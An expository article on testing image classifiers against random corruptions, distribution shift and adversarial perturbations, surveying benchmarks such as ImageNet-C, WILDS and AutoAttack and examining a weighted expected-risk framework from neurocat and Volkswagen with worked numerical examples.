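# Testing machine learning models for random corruptions, distribution shift and adversarial perturbations in one framework

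## The three kinds of input change and how each is tested

Robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and its developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures from the same source that it labels correctly. Accuracy is a good guide to how the model will perform in use only while the inputs resemble the test pictures. Researchers distinguish three ways inputs can differ from those in the test, and they have built separate tests for each.

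Take a camera in a car that classifies road signs. Its developers trained it on sharp daylight photographs from one country.

A random corruption is a change to an input that does not depend on the model being tested. In images from a car's camera, examples include fog, sensor noise at dusk, blur from the car's motion and blocky artefacts from image compression.

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. No single picture needs to be faulty. If the manufacturer sells the car abroad, the camera meets signs with other colours and other lettering, each of them perfectly sharp. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe such a shift as a change in a mixture:

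$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

Each *d* is a domain, a group of related data such as the signs of one country. P_d is the distribution of inputs and labels in that group, and q_d is the group's share of the whole. A shift changes these shares. If a country's share in training was zero, the model has to generalise to a new domain. If the country was rare in training but later makes up much of the driving, the change is a subpopulation shift.

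An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a particular model fail. *RobustBench*, a 2021 benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives the usual definition. For an input x with correct label y, the perturbation is a vector δ from an allowed set Δ such that the classifier's top-ranked class for x + δ is no longer y. Testers choose Δ so that the true label stays the same, typically by capping the size of δ. This cap is called the attack budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by at most eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely change. An attacker with a copy of a car's sign classifier could compute a faint pattern that makes it classify a stop sign as a speed limit. The same pattern might have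 no effect on another manufacturer's classifier.

### Where the categories overlap

The boundaries between the three kinds of change are loose. Fog is a random corruption when a tester adds it artificially to clear photographs. But if a car using the model drives into a valley that is foggy every morning, the real fog is part of a distribution shift, along with low light, wet roads and other local conditions.

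Tests on artificial corruptions and tests on real ones can give different results. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel of a picture to a class such as road or pedestrian. The models were all trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Each was scored on Cityscapes pictures with artificial corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.867 for snow (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation) but only 0.349 for fog. Artificial frost, an overlay of ice on the picture, was a better guide to performance in real fog, at 0.680, than artificial fog was. Averaged over all 15 artificial corruptions, the correlation was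 0.759, so the simulations are a rough guide to which models hold up better, but a good score on simulated fog alone is weak evidence that a model will work well in real fog.

The boundary between the categories also depends on the training data. Blur is unfamiliar to a model trained only on sharp photographs, but not to one trained on billions of pictures from the web, many of them blurred. An attacker can also cause a distribution shift on purpose, as Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. The three terms therefore describe how a change comes about and how it relates to the model and its training data, so the picture alone does not always show which category applies.

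### Expected risk and worst-case risk

Comparing failures requires a measure of how bad an output is, called the loss and written ℓ. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It can also estimate damage, so that overlooking a stop sign has a much higher loss than misreading a parking sign.

Expected risk is the average loss over inputs and perturbations, weighted by how likely each is:

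$$R_{\text{exp}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\ell(f(c(x)),\,y)\,\big]$$

The tester draws an input x and its correct label y from the data distribution D, draws a perturbation c from C according to how often it occurs, applies c to x, and records the loss of the model f. The tester repeats this many times and averages the losses.

Worst-case risk is the average over inputs of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

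$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

To test a model against adversarial perturbations, one also draws an input from D, but then searches the whole allowed set Δ for the perturbation that causes the highest loss on that input, and records only that loss.

Expected risk and worst-case risk can differ widely, as a small invented example shows. A camera looks at four signs, each of which can appear behind any of 100 equally likely noise patterns. It misreads the first sign under 2 of the patterns, the second under none, the third under 1 and the fourth under 5. With a loss of 1 for each misreading and 0 otherwise, the expected risk is 8 errors in 400 cases, or 2%. The worst-case risk is 75%, because three of the four signs have at least one pattern under which the camera misreads them. If the harmful patterns became ten times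 rarer, the expected risk would fall to about 0.2%, but the worst-case risk would stay at 75% because the maximum doesn't depend on how likely each pattern is.

The two formulas differ because the perturbations are chosen differently. Weather and sensor noise are not aimed at the model, so a rare harmful pattern rarely does harm, and an average is the right summary. An attacker who knows the model searches for a pattern that works and uses it every time, even if only one in a million does. Croce and colleagues likewise score corruptions by an average because no attacker is trying to change the decision.

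Testers can estimate an average by sampling, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Computing the exact maximum over all perturbations within an ℓp budget is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice rules it out for large models. Testers run attacks instead. If an attack finds a harmful perturbation, the model has failed on that input. If it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model withstands every allowed perturbation, and a lower bound on the worst-case risk.

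To test for distribution shift, the tester replaces D in both formulas with the distribution in the new place. The tester can then again choose between an average and a maximum, this time over groups of data. In one of the *WILDS* datasets, a classifier of toxic online comments was right in 92.2% of cases on average, but in 56.0% for the demographic group on which it did worst.

### The standard tests

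For random corruptions the reference point is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption from the families of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. An algorithm for random cloud-like textures draws the fog, so that no two pictures have the same cloud. Since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, they scaled each type by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network:

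$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

E is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The mean of the 15 ratios, one for each corruption type, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. In 2019 ResNet-50, then a common network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images and an mCE of 76.7, so on average over the corruption types it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an expectation over corruptions, with probabilities that "approximate the real-world frequency". The mCE, however, gives all 15 types equal weight, so fog counts as much as compression artefacts however common fog is where the model is used.

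Researchers now dispute whether ImageNet-C still tests models on anything unfamiliar. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images resembling its corruptions in LAION, a dataset scraped from the web on which many newer models train. A high score may therefore show only that a model has seen corruptions such as blur before. As a replacement, they designed six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of small pictures and grids of alternating brightness. Scores for nine models pretrained on web data had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on the new set, compared with about 10 on older sets, so the new set separates models better. But ImageNet-C is still difficult for some models. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, averages 25.7% accuracy on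 it, with 37.0% on fog and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. Researchers also still use ImageNet-C alongside newer sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) adds one with ten further corruptions and one with twelve that take the three-dimensional scene into account.

*WILDS* (Koh et al., 2021) is the counterpart for distribution shifts. It contains ten real-world datasets, with shifts between hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries, product reviewers and code repositories. The best-known, Camelyon17, has 455,954 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which the model must classify by whether they contain tumour. A standard model trained on three of the hospitals reached 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the same hospitals, but 70.3% on patches from another of the five, where staining and scanning differ.

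The 93.2% in *WILDS* was measured at the old hospitals, so part of the drop could reflect harder patches at the new one. Koh and colleagues note that a clean comparison would hold the test data fixed. They also selected datasets for large drops and left out shifts that did little harm, including a change of location in object recognition for automated driving, which is close to the road-sign camera. The benchmark therefore shows that a change of place can cause large drops in performance, but it cannot show how often this happens.

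After several years of better models, performance still drops at hospitals outside the training data. A standard network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) scored 0.966 on the training hospitals, and 0.787 and 0.673 at the two others. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) starts from a strong pretrained network, yet accuracy at the new hospital was 0.531 or 0.732, depending on how the experimenters chose among trained versions of the model. Other papers now use the data outside the official ranking. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026), for example, keeps the hospital split but takes its image features from a network pretrained elsewhere.

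In 2020, researchers were testing their own defences against attackers with weak attacks. The usual one was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the picture a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back if it exceeds the budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to a fixed step size and to a loss function whose gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. Their version begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. They combined two variants of it with two existing attacks, one of which, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs, not gradients. The ensemble, AutoAttack, needs no tuning. Under AutoAttack, all but two of more than 50 published models had lower robust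 accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences.

RobustBench publicly ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, using fixed perturbation budgets such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes some designs on which standard attacks are unreliable, such as models with random components. The reported accuracies can still overstate robustness. One listed model kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues reduced this to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

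AutoAttack is still the standard test in 2026, though it is ageing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the evaluation widely considered most reliable. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, published from 2018 to 2024, and 30 in the ImageNet ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs a reduced version that omits one of the four attacks as too weak to matter and uses a quarter of the images, which puts its figures about half a point above the official ones. Owotogbe and colleagues found that the AutoAttack code was last changed in 2023. They classed a tool as inactive if its code had not changed in the previous 180 days, and in January 2026 AutoAttack was one of 22 inactive tools among the 28 robustness tools they examined. Inactive code can still work, but possibly nobody is adapting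 it to new software or new attacks.

### Severity levels, hospitals and pixel budgets

Running all the tests on one model is no longer difficult. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a software package that includes AutoAttack, ImageNet-C and several datasets of distribution-shifted images. Its results still come in different units. Among its featured models, it reports 47.42% accuracy under AutoAttack for one and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 31.4 on ImageNet-C for another. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so higher is better, while mCE measures errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

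Converting everything to accuracy would remove that obstacle and leave a harder one, because the conditions themselves have no common scale.

| Test | What the tester varies | Usual result | How often the condition occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | corruption type, and severity from 1 to 5 | mCE, or average accuracy | equal weight for every type |
| WILDS | hospital, region, user or another domain | average or worst-group score | shares in the collected test data, where these match actual use |
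| AutoAttack and RobustBench | pixel changes within a budget | robust accuracy | no information |

The same severity level can affect accuracy differently depending on the corruption. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from level 3, while shot noise, which imitates the graininess of weak light, does so from level 4. *SwordBench* omits level 5 because the object often disappears from view, while Agnihotri and colleagues use level 3 because they consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Severity levels also can't be translated into a pixel budget. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that common corruptions preserve the true label even when the change is large in pixel distance. For example, a driver can still recognize a stop sign in thick fog, even though the fog changes nearly every pixel of the sign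 by far more than eight steps.

The size of a pixel budget is set by convention, and the result depends heavily on it. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one training method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A change of hospital has no size that a tester could set. In the 2026 experiment, the same network's score fell by 18 percentage points at one unfamiliar hospital and 29 at another, but beforehand each could only be described as "another hospital".

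Information about how often each kind of input occurs in practice is the scarcest. Field data can provide it if the collectors sampled cases as they occur, but Camelyon17 contains equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, unlike the mix a pathologist sees. An attack test can't show how often attacks happen, because it assumes that one is happening.

### What a combined score needs

Combining the results of several tests into one composite score requires a common unit. The loss is the natural choice, provided that it means the same thing in every test. For example, the same misread road sign must count as the same amount of damage whether fog or an attacker caused the error.

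A combined error rate also needs weights. Suppose a camera misreads 1% of road signs in ordinary conditions, 4% in fog, 12% abroad and 45% under attack (all figures in this example are invented). The plain average of the three difficult conditions is about 20%. If fog accounts for 10% of all sign readings, foreign roads for 5%, attacks for 0.01% and ordinary driving for the rest, the weighted error rate is 1.85%. If attacks made up 1% of readings instead, it would be 2.29%. Weather services can supply the share of foggy hours, but there is no comparable record for the share of attacks. The 45% is also a worst-case rate, while the other rates are averages.

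The sum is meaningful only for a stated list of scenarios, each a combination of a data distribution and a type of perturbation under which testers examine the model. The example leaves out fog abroad and snow, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. If two manufacturers used different lists, their published scores would not be comparable.

Finally, someone has to decide which score is good enough. Owotogbe and colleagues describe the central question of robustness as whether performance stays within an "acceptable tolerance" under specified changes, so others must set the tolerance. RobustBench ranks models, but ranking first does not make a model fit for use on the road. With a hypothetical limit of 2%, the camera above passes if attacks make up 0.01% of readings and fails if they make up 1%, even though its test results are the same in both cases.

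## Expected damage over weighted scenarios (neurocat and Volkswagen, 2020)

In 2020, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues at the German AI-testing company neurocat and the carmaker Volkswagen proposed a composite score with the loss as its common unit. Their paper, *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, estimates the damage a model would cause in each of several scenarios, weights each estimate by how likely the scenario is, and adds up the results. They intended the score to help buyers of vision systems for self-driving cars choose the model with the lowest risk in the place where the car will drive.

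The most common measure of robustness at the time was the average size of the smallest change that makes a classifier err:

$$\rho_1(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{r}\|r\|_2\ \text{ such that } f(x+r)\text{ is wrong}\Big]$$

Schwerdtner and colleagues object that this distance ignores how likely the critical change *r* is and how much harm the error does. In their view, a highly damaging perturbation that practically never occurs calls for less action than a milder one that occurs regularly. Suppose the smallest change that makes a sign classifier fail is a pixel pattern no camera would ever produce, while ordinary drizzle, a slightly larger change, also makes it fail. ρ₁ depends only on the pixel pattern. Worst-case risk includes a loss but also ignores probabilities. Formal verification, which proves that no change up to a given size alters a network's output, did not scale to industrial networks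 without losing rigour, and rain has no natural size limit in pixels anyway.

### From decision theory to the risk of a model

They took their own definition from statistical decision theory, citing Berger's 1985 textbook. A decision function *d* turns an observation *x* into an action, and a loss *L* rates the action. The risk of *d* is its average loss over all observations:

$$R(d)=\int L(d(x))\,d\mathbb{P}(x)$$

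Some decision procedures also involve chance, for example when an inspector tosses a coin in doubtful cases. The action then depends on the observation and on a random draw δ, so the average has to run over both:

$$R(d^*)=\int\!\!\int L(d^*(x,\delta))\,d\mathbb{P}_x(\delta)\,d\mathbb{P}(x)$$

The inner integral averages over the draws for one observation, and the outer integral averages over observations. The subscript in ℙₓ means that the distribution of draws may differ between observations.

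In decision theory, δ belongs to the person or procedure that decides. Schwerdtner and colleagues moved it to the input. They split the random decision into a fixed classifier *f* and a random change to the picture, so that d\*(x, δ) = f(x + δ). For the loss, it makes no difference whether the classifier wavers at random between two answers or random noise on the lens tips it from one to the other. The risk of a classifier in its environment is therefore

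$$\rho(f)=\int\!\!\int L(f(x+\delta))\,d\mathbb{P}_x(\delta)\,d\mathbb{P}(x)$$

This is expected risk, written with integrals. *L* also depends on the correct label of *x*, which is omitted from the notation. If the model has random components, as some defences against attacks do, a third integral averages over those. A tester can add the same noise to any picture, but a five-degree rotation changes the pixel values differently in each picture, so for rotations *x* + δ means the rotated picture rather than a literal sum.

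The loss can rate a model's actions directly if the model acts on its own. When the model only supplies information to a larger system, such as a car's route planner, a tester could also model the planner. Schwerdtner and colleagues prefer to include the damage from the planner's worse decisions in the loss, since this keeps the evaluation simpler. For a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, they point out that the number of wrong pixels can be a poor guide to damage. Missing a pedestrian on a surface the model has labelled drivable is more serious than missing one elsewhere, even if both cover the same number of pixels. They do not construct such a loss. Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Risk-based assessment of AI in medicine* reports that plain accuracy remains a common measure for medical classifiers, even where errors differ greatly in harm.

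One of their formulas has the loss the wrong way round. To show that ordinary robustness tests are a special case of the framework, they set *L* to 1 if the predicted class equals the true class and to 0 otherwise, so the average of *L* is the model's accuracy. A model that is right in 96% of cases would have a "risk" of 0.96 and one that is right in 93% would have a "risk" of 0.93, so choosing the lowest risk would select the worse model. Changing "equals" to "does not equal" in the condition corrects the formula and doesn't affect the rest of the framework.

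### Where each kind of change enters

The inner distribution ℙₓ describes random corruptions. To test for fog, the tester specifies how often it occurs and how dense it is, then averages the losses over ℙₓ.

The framework represents a distribution shift as a change in the outer distribution ℙ. To test a car that will be sold abroad, the tester replaces the pictures from the home country with pictures from the new one. If the car will be driven in both countries, ℙ mixes the two sets of pictures in proportion to the amount of driving in each. A subpopulation shift changes only these proportions, so a tester who has measured the risk in each country can calculate the new overall risk without running the model again. If a country is missing from the test data, the tester needs new labelled pictures from it.

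ℙₓ also represents adversarial perturbations, but it now depends on the model and the picture. An attack algorithm computes one perturbation for each picture, so ℙₓ gives that perturbation a probability of one, and the inner average reduces to a single loss. If the algorithm always found the most harmful perturbation within the attack budget, the double integral would equal the worst-case risk. Real algorithms can fail to find it, so the result describes the model's susceptibility to one attack. Schwerdtner and colleagues would cover several attack budgets by computing the risk separately for each.

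The neurocat and Volkswagen driving example uses a separate figure for how often attacks happen. A car operates in a city with regular fog and rain, and there is a 0.1% chance that someone has altered one of the street signs with a perturbation computed on a different network. This probability lets an attack result be added to averages over weather, because even the most harmful perturbation does damage only as often as someone uses it. However, the 0.1% is an assumption, and attackers can change how often they strike. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, could not even reduce the effort an attack requires to a single number.

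### Key risk indicators

Nobody can evaluate the double integral exactly for a real camera, so testers estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which means averaging over random samples:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}L\big(f(x_j+\delta_\ell)\big)$$

With *n* pictures and *m* perturbations, the model has to run *n* · *m* times. The precision of the estimate depends on the two numbers separately. If the tester draws the perturbations independently of the pictures and applies all of them to every picture, a standard result gives the variance as

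$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\rho)=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{x\delta}^2}{nm}$$

Here σ_x² measures how much the pictures differ in difficulty, σ_δ² how much the perturbations differ in harm, and σ_xδ² the variation that comes from particular combinations of the two. Suppose a model misreads the same 5% of signs under every noise pattern and never misreads the rest. With 100 pictures, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points whether the tester applies ten noise patterns or ten thousand, and only adding pictures would reduce it.

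Drawing samples from the whole environment at once would also waste most of the effort. If attacks make up 0.1% of inputs, 10,000 random draws contain only about ten of them. Schwerdtner and colleagues test each situation separately instead. They pair every data distribution with every type of perturbation, estimate the risk ρ̂ᵢ of each pair, and then combine the estimates:

$$\hat\rho=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat\rho_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

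Each ρ̂ᵢ is a key risk indicator, the model's estimated expected risk in one scenario. Combining two data distributions (city streets and country roads) with four conditions (clear weather, fog, rain and an attack) gives eight indicators.

The weighted sum equals the expected risk in the whole environment if each weight αᵢ is the share of inputs that belong to scenario *i*, just as an overall average is computed from group averages. For a pair such as fog and city driving, the weight has to be the share of inputs that have both. If fog occurs mostly on country roads, multiplying the overall share of fog by the share of city driving gives too much weight to fog in the city. The weights should not reflect the seriousness of the damage if the loss already does, because the same damage would then count twice.

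The scenarios should also include conditions that occur together. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* allows a type of perturbation to be a combination of several, but the tester has to think of the combination. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that stop-sign detection broke down severely when several extreme environmental conditions coincided and a tree hid part of the view. A tester who measured each condition alone could miss such a breakdown.

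Keeping the indicators separate also helps developers find the cause of a high risk. If a model misses pedestrians mainly in pictures with simulated rain, developers can check whether the training data contained too few rainy scenes or whether the network's design makes it sensitive to that type of noise. A single average over the whole environment would not show that the failures occur mainly in rain.

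*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the term "key risk indicator" differently, to mean a measurement of an AI system's behaviour, such as a benchmark score, that serves as indirect evidence for a parameter in a larger risk model. An expert might use this measurement to estimate how often something happens in the real world. Schwerdtner and colleagues treat the indicator itself as an estimate of risk, which is justified only if the test data and the loss represent the real situation well.

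### The risk tensor

Running the network is the most expensive part of the test. To avoid repeating it, Schwerdtner and colleagues store every individual loss in an array with four indices, which they call the risk tensor:

$$R_{i,j,k,\ell}=L_i(f(x_j+\delta_{k,\ell}))$$

The index *i* stands for the loss function, *j* for the picture, *k* for the type of perturbation and ℓ for one random sample of that type.

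A test might use two loss functions, 10,000 pictures and six types of corruption with 20 samples each (invented sizes). The network then classifies 1.2 million altered pictures, and the tensor holds 2.4 million losses, which take up about ten megabytes. To get the fog indicator for one loss function, the tester averages the 200,000 entries for fog. If new weather data raise the share of fog from 8% to 12%, the tester changes two weights in the sum without running the network again. Testers can also average over a subset of pictures, such as those taken at night, or add a seventh corruption later and run the network only for that one.

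Retraining the network does require new runs to compute a new tensor. So does changing the loss function, because the tensor doesn't contain the network's outputs. A tester who expects to revise the loss can avoid these runs by storing the outputs as well.

For attacks, the four-index tensor would be almost entirely useless. An attack computes a perturbation for one particular picture. With 10,000 pictures there are 10,000 perturbations, and a full tensor would have room for all 100 million pairings, although the tester needs only the 10,000 in which a perturbation meets its own picture. Schwerdtner and colleagues therefore drop one index:

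$$R^{\text{adv}}_{i,j,k}=L_i(f(x_j+\delta_{k,j}))$$

Three attacks, two loss functions and 10,000 pictures give 60,000 entries. This saves storage, but computing an entry can take much longer, since many attacks run the network repeatedly to find a perturbation. The search must also be repeated for every new model, whereas one set of simulated fog layers can be reused for all models.

When the attack tensor holds several loss functions, its entries for a damage-based loss can be too low. The attacker in the test pursues one aim, usually to cause any error, and the tester then rates the same altered picture under every loss. A perturbation that makes the model mistake a stop sign for a no-parking sign achieves that aim, but another might have made the model mistake it for a speed limit sign and done more damage.

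### Twenty networks on CIFAR-10

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 residual networks (ResNets), a common family of image classifiers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Thirteen had 72 layers and seven had 114, and they differed in what their developers had done to make them robust.

| Training | How it is meant to help | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | baseline | 2 |
| defensive distillation | the network learns from another network's probabilities instead of fixed labels | 6 |
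| Gaussian noise | the network sees noisy pictures during training | 4 |
| guided complement entropy | the training loss also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes | 2 |
| Parseval regularisation | a constraint keeps layers from amplifying small changes | 3 |
| adversarial training | the network sees attacked pictures during training | 3 |

The experimenters used four groups of perturbations. They simulated sensor faults by changing brightness and contrast, adding shadows and rotating the pictures. They added random noise that was Gaussian, uniform or salt-and-pepper, the last of which turns scattered pixels black or white. They simulated weather by laying randomly generated rain or fog over the pictures. They also used three existing attack algorithms: the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner,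 which search for small perturbations that change the class.

The study's loss is 1 if the perturbation changes the predicted class and 0 if it does not. This works as a loss, but it can differ from classification error. If the prediction is compared with the network's own answer on the clean picture, a network that labels every picture a frog has a class-change risk of zero. Someone choosing a model would also need its accuracy on clean pictures, and the study's perturbations do not include the case of no perturbation.

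The numerical results appear only in charts, and the text does not identify the network with the lowest final risk. Adding Gaussian noise and standard image augmentations to the training data, or adding adversarial noise, made the networks more robust to random noise and to attacks by similar amounts. Guided complement entropy made them significantly more robust to attacks but left their vulnerability to the other perturbations about the same. An overall score alone would not have revealed this difference, which is a good argument for separate indicators.

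The finding about attacks is less certain than the one about noise. When a change to the training loss improves results only under attack, the networks could be truly more robust, or the attacks could have failed for the technical reasons that Croce and Hein identified. Testing the same networks with AutoAttack would help show which explanation is right.

The case study also leaves out much of what distinguishes the framework from earlier tests. Schwerdtner and colleagues write that their method can assess random corruptions, distribution shifts from a changing environment and adversarial perturbations. But they tested all 20 networks on altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 test pictures. The outer distribution ℙ never changed, and only the synthetic rain and fog represented a new environment. Such overlays can be poor substitutes for real weather, as Agnihotri and colleagues found with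 fog.

The final score was the plain mean of all the key risk indicators, so it didn't use likelihoods either. Attacks have a quarter of the weight whether the mean is taken over the four groups or the twelve perturbation types, which is 250 times the 0.1% in the driving example. Weather has a quarter of the weight if the mean is taken over groups, but a sixth if it is taken over types.

Even within a group, testers can weight some scenarios more heavily than others without meaning to. The indicator for sensor faults is an average over all samples, so if a tester draws 50 rotations per picture but only ten changes of brightness, rotations count five times as much, whether or not they are five times as common in use. Schwerdtner and colleagues note that users can set weights at this stage to match real frequencies. They call the study preliminary and say that meaningful loss functions and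 data distributions for real applications still have to be created. The study shows that the computation is feasible, but it does not test whether the resulting number predicts damage in use.

### When the weights decide which model is better

An example with invented figures shows how much the difference between a weighted sum and a plain mean matters. A manufacturer has to choose between two sign classifiers, A and B, and counts every misread sign as a loss of 1.

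| Scenario | Share of inputs | A errs | B errs | Added to A's risk | Added to B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 89.9% | 4% | 7% | 3.60 points | 6.29 points |
| fog | 8% | 20% | 12% | 1.60 points | 0.96 points |
| rain | 2% | 15% | 10% | 0.30 points | 0.20 points |
| attack | 0.1% | 90% | 40% | 0.09 points | 0.04 points |
| total | 100% | | | 5.6% | 7.5% |

A has the lower weighted risk, with about 19 fewer errors than B per 1,000 signs. The plain mean of the four error rates is 32.3% for A and 17.3% for B, so the manufacturer would choose B if it used that measure. The plain mean weights all four scenarios equally, as if one in four signs had been tampered with.

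The weighted ranking of the two models reverses if attacks make up more than about 3.7% of inputs, with the increase taken from clean inputs. It also reverses if attacks stay at 0.1% but an error under attack does more than about 39 times as much damage as an ordinary one. Errors under attack may do more damage on average, even if the same accident counts the same whether or not an attack caused it, because an attacker can pick the stop sign at the busiest junction.

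The two conditions work together. If *a* is the share of attacks and *k* the cost of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error, the models are equal when

$$k=\frac{1.96-3a}{50a}$$

| Share of attacks | Relative cost at which B becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 |
| 0.5% | 7.8 |
| 1% | 3.9 |
| 2% | 1.9 |
| 3.7% | 1 |

At an attack share of 1%, the choice would reverse if an error under attack did only about four times as much damage as other errors. The choice also depends on how common fog is. If fog made up about 25% of inputs instead of 8%, again replacing clean inputs, B would have the lower risk even with attacks at 0.1%. So the manufacturer might reasonably fit A in one region and B in another.

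A choice between two models does not always require exact weights. With every error counted as 1, A's risk minus B's, in percentage points, is

$$-3+11\,p_{\text{fog}}+8\,p_{\text{rain}}+53\,p_{\text{attack}}$$

where each *p* is a share between 0 and 1 and clean inputs make up the rest. Suppose the manufacturer is confident only that fog lies between 4% and 15%, rain between 1% and 5%, and attacks between 0 and 1%. Since the formula is linear, its extremes occur at the ends of these ranges. A is ahead by 0.4 points in the least favourable case and by 2.5 in the most favourable, so it is the better choice throughout. If attacks might reach 2%, B wins by 0.1 points in the least favourable case, and the manufacturer would have to narrow one of the ranges before choosing.

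The weights also affect how many pictures each scenario needs. With 1,000 separate pictures per model in every scenario, the standard error of the difference between A and B would be about 0.9 points, nearly all of it from the clean scenario. The attack results are less precise, but their weight is only 0.1%, so they add very little to that error. A plain mean would require much more precise attack results.

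### Checking rankings against other weights

Recent benchmarks outside robustness testing have begun to publish such checks. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, combines business results, reliability and continuity with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This score is also linear, so its developers could recompute it exactly from the stored averages of the three parts, as a tester can when reweighting key risk indicators. When they raised the weight of reliability to 0.4 and lowered that of business results to 0.5, only the fifth and sixth of the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, swapped places. Counting business results alone did not change the original order.

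The developers did not recompute which models pass, however, because they had set the pass marks for the original weights. Similarly, if a car had a legal limit on its composite score, anyone who changed the weights would have to reconsider the limit.

Three sets of weights are a small sample. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how hands interact with objects, lets the weight of each of its six categories range from 1/12 to 1/4. In steps of 1/60, that allows 88,913 sets of weights that add up to one. The paper combines such checks with an estimate of sampling error. On a subset of 200 cases, the leading model was still 3.03 points ahead of a competitor after one component of the score was removed (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 5.05). A ranking that holds under both kinds of check is much more useful to a buyer who disagrees with the published weights.

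Such stability depends on the models and on how far the weights may move. Scoring each model by its worst result instead of its average can change the ranking considerably. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limited validity of evaluation scores, compared the two rules on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 language models and ten tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, but one model moved by 21 places and the two top fives had no model in common. On a second leaderboard with 22 models, four of the top five were the same. The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether the choice of a single model would change with the rule.

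Some benchmarks average models' ranks instead of their scores, so adding an irrelevant model can change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt explain this by comparing benchmarks to elections in which tasks vote on models, and applying Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems. Expected risk avoids this problem because model A's risk does not depend on whether anyone has tested model B. But Zhang and Hardt also found a strong trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and its stability under irrelevant changes. A list of scenarios that covers fog, foreign roads and attacks is diverse by design, and the more the ranking of models differs between scenarios, the more the overall result depends on the weights.

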